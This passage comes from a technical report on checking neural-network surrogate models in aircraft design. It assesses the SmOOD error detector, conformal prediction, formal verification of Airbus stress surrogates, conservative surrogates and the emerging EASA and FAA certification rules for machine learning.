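The detection experiment compared SmOOD with only one other method, a rule of thumb. The rule checks a Gaussian process's prediction against the simulated results of the most similar known designs, and sends the new design to the simulator if the differences vary too much. It caught 10% of the bad predictions for takeoff weight and field length and 2% for time to climb.

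The Gaussian process was a weak baseline. The researchers set its threshold to accept 95% of validation designs, so it could flag only about 5%. Since 41% of its time-to-climb predictions counted as bad, its recall on that measure could hardly have exceeded 12%. Only 14% of its flags on that measure were correct, so flagging designs at random would have worked better. The baseline also monitored a different model from SmOOD, with different labels, so the difference in their results partly reflects the difference between the Gaussian process and the network.

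Ben Braiek and colleagues tried no other detector on the network itself. An ensemble would have been easy to add, since training a tuned network for time to climb took about two minutes and training five would have taken about eleven minutes. A second useful check would be to train the same classifier on the 15 design variables instead of the sensitivity profile. If it did equally well, SmOOD would be learning which parts of the design space are difficult, and local sensitivity would add nothing.

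Some newer work uses conformal prediction, which turns past errors into intervals. Engineers measure the errors on a set of calibration designs and use one of the largest as the margin for future predictions. With 99 calibration designs, the 90th smallest error gives a margin that should cover the truth 90% of the time. Jia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates*, apply this method to car aerodynamics to help engineers choose which shapes to check by simulation. For pressure and friction on the car's surface, they also train the network to estimate how large its errors will be, so the margin is wider where the prediction is harder. SmOOD's profile could in principle supply that error estimate.

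SmOOD's risk score has no comparable guarantee, but the conformal guarantee may not hold during optimization. It assumes that new designs come from the same source as the calibration designs, while an optimizer moves away from typical designs toward those with the best predicted scores.

### Inside a real search

The SmOOD researchers measured errors and running times on a fixed set of test designs, then presented the results as the benefit of hybrid optimization. They didn't run an actual optimization, where each prediction influences which design comes next.

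Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity*, describe how a surrogate's erratic predictions away from its training data can lead an optimizer to poor designs. To counter this, they measure how sensitive the predictions are to small changes in the network's weights, and train the network to reduce that sensitivity. Their improved results on a range of design benchmarks support the idea that an unstable prediction deserves less trust. They don't test whether sensitivity to the inputs, which SmOOD measures, identifies individual bad predictions.

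At the test set's rates, a search through 10,000 designs would leave about 10 bad predictions undetected for takeoff weight, 30 for field length and 37 for time to climb. These are few, but they could include the errors that mislead an optimizer. The Bombardier engineers' warning about unnoticed errors is a good reason to have a detector and to test it inside an optimizer.

A simpler safeguard is to simulate the best designs a search finds. In *Surrogate Assisted Pedestrian Protection Design via a Foundation Model Orchestrated Workflow* (2026), an evolutionary search evaluates thousands of car designs with a surrogate, and engineers then validate selected candidates by simulation. They can use conformal intervals to find candidates close to a safety limit, where a modest error could change the decision. SmOOD's score does not account for how close a design is to the limit, so SmOOD may send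 a design whose predicted field length is far below the limit to the simulator and accept one that barely meets it.

Simulating the final design at Bombardier would take a few seconds and would show whether its score came from a prediction error. However, this check would miss any better designs that the search had rejected because the network underrated them. SmOOD can help with those because it checks every design during the search.

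Engineers could also test SmOOD on designs outside the training ranges. *Neural Operators for Design-Space Surrogate Modeling of Tendon-Actuated Continuum Robots* (2026) reports a similar test of surrogate models for flexible robots, with design parameters up to 20% beyond the training range. Some models that were more accurate within that range extrapolated worse than their simpler counterparts. Simulating 200 aircraft designs outside the training ranges would take about 18 minutes at Bombardier.

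### Retraining on the flagged designs

In his thesis, Ben Braiek notes that SmOOD only flags designs, and he proposes an active version that would also store them and use them to retrain the network. The Bombardier engineers suggested doing this after every optimization cycle. Retraining would be simpler than in the physics-guided method, where engineers know only which way an output should move, because the simulator has already computed the correct outputs for the flagged designs. If the network improved, later searches would need fewer simulator runs.

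The researchers haven't reported results for this version, but other engineers have developed a similar idea. In *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design* (2026), when a detector flags a new shape, the program simulates many slightly deformed versions of it and uses the results to train a new branch of the network for that family of shapes. This takes more computing than storing only the flagged design, but it gives the network enough data to learn the surrounding region.

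An active SmOOD would also have to retrain its classifier each time the network changed, because every sensitivity profile would change too. It would never learn from the bad predictions it missed, since those designs don't reach the simulator. Simulating a small random sample of unflagged designs would catch a few of them and let engineers check whether SmOOD's recall drops during a real search.

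## Whether checks built on engineering knowledge are enough for safety-critical use

The physics-guided method and SmOOD both rely on what engineers know about aircraft. In his thesis, Ben Braiek presents them as part of a general approach in which engineers test a network against their knowledge of the system it models. Much of his case for it rests on weaknesses in the alternatives.

### The argument for using engineering knowledge

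Held-out tests tend to share the biases of the training data. Adversarial attacks search beyond that data for small input changes that cause large errors, but the inputs they find may never occur in practice. Coverage measures track how much of a network's internal structure a set of tests activates, and Ben Braiek sees no evidence that higher coverage reveals more faults. Uncertainty estimates can flag bad predictions, but he argues that they become less reliable on unfamiliar inputs, where engineers need them most.

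He also gives a more positive reason, which is that every test needs an expected answer. For an image classifier, that answer is often easy to find, since a slightly darker photograph of a dog still shows a dog. When a network predicts a number, a change in the input should usually change the output too. Without another flight or simulation, engineers can work out the direction of that change only from their knowledge of the physics.

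Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, make the role of engineering knowledge more explicit. They call a model robust if its performance stays at or above a permitted level when its inputs change within a specified range. Engineers have to specify both the range and the level, because "robust" means little without them. The permitted level depends on the use, so a model for clinical decisions needs a stricter one than a spam filter. The chapter treats accuracy on familiar data as necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

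Sensitivity rules fit this definition only partly. They specify the range of changes and a tolerance, but they measure consistency with physics instead of accuracy.

The criticisms of the alternatives vary in strength. The one about held-out tests is sound, and collecting better data is harder than it may seem. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a study commissioned by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), tested methods for judging whether a dataset covers the conditions a model will face. No single method was enough, and all of them needed expert analysis.

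The criticism of coverage also holds up. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that conventional software coverage is nearly meaningless for a neural network, because one test can exercise every neuron. Researchers designed newer measures to avoid this problem, and Ben Braiek claims only that evidence for them is missing.

The objection to adversarial attacks applies only to the inputs they search. Engineers can restrict an attack to realistic conditions, as the physics-guided method does.

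The claim about uncertainty estimates is too broad. In *Towards Trustworthy Surrogate Models for Augmenting Certification*, Heidari, Werthen-Brabants and colleagues trained an ensemble of networks to predict conditions in aircraft fuel tanks. They left maintenance flights, which start with unusual oxygen levels, out of the training data. When they tested the ensemble on those flights, the networks' predictions differed from one another noticeably more, as they should. They still found the ensemble overconfident at times.

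Even if every criticism were correct, that would show only that engineering knowledge is useful, not that checks built on it are enough. Ben Braiek accepts this, writing that such testing "cannot guarantee 100% reliability", so he offers SmOOD as a second safeguard. The limitations he lists at the end of the thesis are mostly features he would like to add, such as using the physics penalty when choosing a network's structure as well as when retraining it.

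The rules are incomplete, which is a more serious limitation than the ones he lists. The anti-icing rules leave out slats and flaps, for example, so the network could respond absurdly to them without breaking any directional rule. Experts are also most likely to write rules for the behavior they understand best, which may not be where the network is weakest.

### Proving that a rule holds

Unlike a search, formal verification can prove that no violation remains in a region of inputs, because it reasons mathematically about every input there. Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024), in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, tried it on prototype surrogates at Airbus. Each network predicts 81 stresses in an aircraft's structure from 216 loads, so that engineers can plan maintenance for individual aircraft. It has two hidden layers of 165 neurons each,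 or about 77,000 parameters in total.

The property they checked is local stability, meaning that small changes in the loads should cause only small changes in the stresses. Each load may vary by up to 5% of its value. For every predicted stress $f_i(x)$, the prediction $f_i(x')$ for the changed loads must then satisfy

$$|f_i(x')-f_i(x)| \le \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |f_i(x)| \le 10 \\ 0.05\,|f_i(x)| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

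A test point fails if even one of its 81 stresses breaks the limit. The researchers ran three checks, starting with a cheap one:

1. An adversarial attack follows the network's slopes toward a violation. If it finds one, the point is unstable.
2. A bounding method calculates limits that the outputs can't exceed anywhere in the region. If these fall within the permitted range, the point is stable. If they don't, the result is inconclusive, because the calculated limits may be too loose.
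3. An exact solver represents the whole network as a set of equations and on/off choices, one for each neuron. It either finds a violation or proves that there isn't one.

They applied the checks to 1,000 test points. The table shows the results for one network after 2 passes through the training data and another after 500.

| | 2 passes | 500 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Attack found a violation | 442 points | 448 points |
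| Bounds proved stability | 554 points | 529 points |
| Exact solver proved stability | 4 points | 23 points |
| Time for all three checks | 17 seconds | 320 seconds |
| Time with the exact solver alone | 267 seconds | 1,091 seconds |

The attack found a violation at every unstable point and the slower methods found no more, so search was enough to identify the faults in this study. The proofs added certainty about the other 55% of points.

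Every point finished within the five minutes allowed, so the method didn't reach a scaling limit here. But the exact solver averaged about 1 second per remaining point for the first network and 13 seconds for the second, though both have the same structure. Ducoffe and colleagues expect verification to slow down further as they make the networks more stable. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) lists poor scaling to larger networks as a weakness of exact methods. The proofs also cover only the immediate surroundings of 1,000 points, not the whole range of loads the network might receive.

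A proof's usefulness also depends on the property it proves. In an invented example, one load adds 300 to a stress and another subtracts 200, for a total of 100. If the first load rises by 5% and the second falls by 5%, the true stress becomes $315-190=125$, a change of 25%, so a perfectly accurate network would fail the test. Some of the 45% of points that failed could be cases like this. The researchers suggest investigating looser limits, but they don't report whether predictions were less accurate at the unstable points. Engineers would need to know whether they were before treating instability as a sign of error, as SmOOD does.

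Verification therefore needs engineering knowledge as much as search does, and the two methods could work well together. Ducoffe lists partial monotonicity among the properties that surrogates may have to satisfy. It is essentially a sensitivity rule, requiring an output to move in one direction as certain inputs increase. The anti-icing network has only eight inputs and fewer parameters than the Airbus networks, so proving its rules around each of the 90 flight points may be feasible. This would be harder than the Airbus problem in one respect, because the physics-guided search covers much larger regions, and calculated bounds become looser as regions grow.

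Formal verification makes the most sense for a small network that will stay fixed for a long time and whose errors could be dangerous. In early design, engineers retrain the network often and can run the simulator in seconds, so the effort of verifying it would usually outweigh the benefit.

### Building surrogates that err on the safe side

For some quantities, an error in one direction is much worse than in the other. A surrogate that overestimates the runway length an aircraft needs may lead the airline to carry less cargo than it could, but an underestimate may cause the aircraft to run off the end of the runway.

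Engineers can sometimes guarantee that a network never underestimates. Suppose that the high-fidelity model $f$ increases with every input. (An input that lowers the output can be given a minus sign.) They build a network $g$ that also increases with every input, for example by allowing no negative weights, and divide the input space into boxes. In each box, $a$ is the corner where all inputs are lowest and $b$ the corner where all are highest. If $g(a) \ge f(b)$ for every box, then for any input $x$ in a box

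$$f(x) \le f(b) \le g(a) \le g(x)$$

The network's prediction is therefore never below the high-fidelity model's, even for inputs nobody has simulated. The guarantee again depends on engineering knowledge, because it fails if $f$ doesn't increase with every input. It also doesn't ensure that $f$ matches reality.

This approach takes more simulation time and makes the network less accurate. Splitting the range of each of the SmOOD study's 15 variables in half gives 32,768 boxes, which would take about two days to simulate at 5.4 seconds a run. Boxes that large would force the network to overestimate heavily, and the number of boxes grows very quickly as they get smaller. The approach suits quantities that depend on few inputs and for which it is clear whether high or low values are dangerous. It is a poor fit for design optimization because uneven overestimates could make the optimizer reject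 good designs.

The fuel-tank surrogate uses a safety margin without a guarantee. Aircraft can reduce the risk of a fuel-tank explosion by pumping nitrogen-enriched air into the tanks. To certify such a system, engineers simulate more than 10,000 flights and estimate what share of the time a fleet's tanks would be flammable. Heidari and colleagues, from Ghent University and Boeing, trained networks on 12,000 simulated flights to predict ten temperatures and nine oxygen levels for each minute. A minute counts as flammable if at least one temperature is in the dangerous range and at least one oxygen level is above a limit. Engineers can make the surrogate more cautious by widening the temperature range or lowering the oxygen limit. It then misses fewer flammable minutes but raises more false alarms.

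The ensemble identified 98.6% of the flammable minutes, and 97.5% of the minutes it flagged were flammable. Its overall accuracy was 99.97%, but a model that called every minute safe would be about 99.3% accurate, because the published scores imply that only about 0.7% of minutes were flammable. Misses and false alarms largely cancel out in the fleet-wide total, so the ensemble's count of flammable minutes would be about 1% too high. An overcount is the safer error, but nothing ensures that the ensemble would also overcount for a new aircraft.

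Reliable uncertainty estimates took a lot of computation. The average error stopped improving much after a few networks, but the share of true values inside the predicted ranges leveled off only at around 23 networks. An ensemble of five, which would be a less computationally demanding alternative to SmOOD, might therefore improve accuracy without giving dependable warnings. An adjustable margin is most useful when engineers have plenty of simulations to calibrate it and can tolerate false alarms.

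### What regulators ask for

How much assurance a surrogate needs depends on how people use its output. In early design, a bad prediction wastes time and money, but engineers can still catch it in later simulations and tests. Aviation regulators certify the finished aircraft and its equipment, not each program used to explore ideas. SmOOD is a tool for early design, and the need for it is mainly economic.

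The standard is higher when a surrogate's output becomes evidence for certification, as with the fuel tanks, because an error could hide a hazard from the regulator. Rules for this use are still at an early stage. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows work on trustworthy AI tools separately from the agency's main AI rulemaking. EASA has also funded research on the subject. ZHAW's *Case Study Training Material* (2024) describes learned models in a flight simulation of an electric vertical take-off aircraft. Its developers at the Swiss university say the approach could support development, certification and operation, and they call for changes to aviation standards to allow it, though their views don't commit EASA.

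The most detailed guidance concerns systems that run on board or otherwise take part in operations. For these, EASA asks for "learning assurance". Bezzecchi and colleagues explain this as evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model works well enough on new and disturbed inputs. Developers must document their data, show that it suits the intended conditions, and put a measurable bound on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs. Neither of Khomh and Ben Braiek's methods provides such a bound.

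These checks could still supply part of the evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues include automated test generation, runtime monitors and formal methods among the techniques being explored for showing compliance. The physics-guided search is a form of automated test generation, and SmOOD is a runtime monitor. But SmOOD would need a different fallback on board an aircraft, where a flight computer may be unable to run the simulator. The system might have to withhold its answer or use a cautious default.

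EASA's rules are still proposals. The first, from November 2025, responds to the European Union's AI Act and sets out what the agency calls detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also released new draft guidance for a ten-week consultation. It extends the existing guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to systems that operate with little or no human involvement.

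The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has worked case by case. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to demonstrate the safety of a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network replaces an algorithm that needs too much computing, so it is in effect an onboard surrogate. Collins deliberately chose a function whose safety stakes are low because the pilot makes the decision. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA wants evidence about the finished model, including its expected error, the completeness of its data and its sensitivity to input changes. Both Bombardier methods measure sensitivity, so they fit this approach fairly well.

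The two regulators may eventually share a technical standard. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write standards for the aerospace industry, are developing one for machine learning under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

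The first edition won't settle how to handle the most safety-critical components. Aviation grades components by how serious a failure could be, with level A for those whose failure could be catastrophic. Writing in about mid-2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that the committee planned to cover only levels C and D and had not reached agreement on A or B. EASA also intended to exclude A and B at first. The FAA thought the draft focused too much on how developers build a model and too little on testing the result.

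On these terms, good results from the physics-guided tests and SmOOD would not be enough to certify an onboard network, even at the lower levels. Developers would also need evidence about the data, the training process and the final software. At levels A and B, they would have no agreed route to approval.

### DEEL's second phase and use of the methods

DEEL has already had some influence on this work. Bezzecchi and colleagues list a 2021 white paper by the programme's certification group, published in Toulouse, among the documents the standards committee considered. Khomh leads research on reliability in the programme's second phase in Quebec, which runs from 2026 to 2031. According to IID, other researchers lead work on robustness, interpretability and agency, and the aim is to turn the first phase's results into systems companies can deploy. The plans include foundation models, which are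 large general-purpose networks and much harder to verify than the small networks in the Bombardier studies.

There is no public sign yet that either Bombardier method has made that transition. In its account of the first phase, IID mentions practical work on pilot alertness, predictive maintenance and interpretability, but not the physics-guided method or SmOOD. Neither the company nor the researchers appear to have announced regular use of either method, and no independent team appears to have reproduced or extended them. An exact reproduction would be difficult because the designs and flight data belong to Bombardier, but other teams could test both methods on public aerodynamics data, such as the benchmark cases from Bekemeyer and colleagues.
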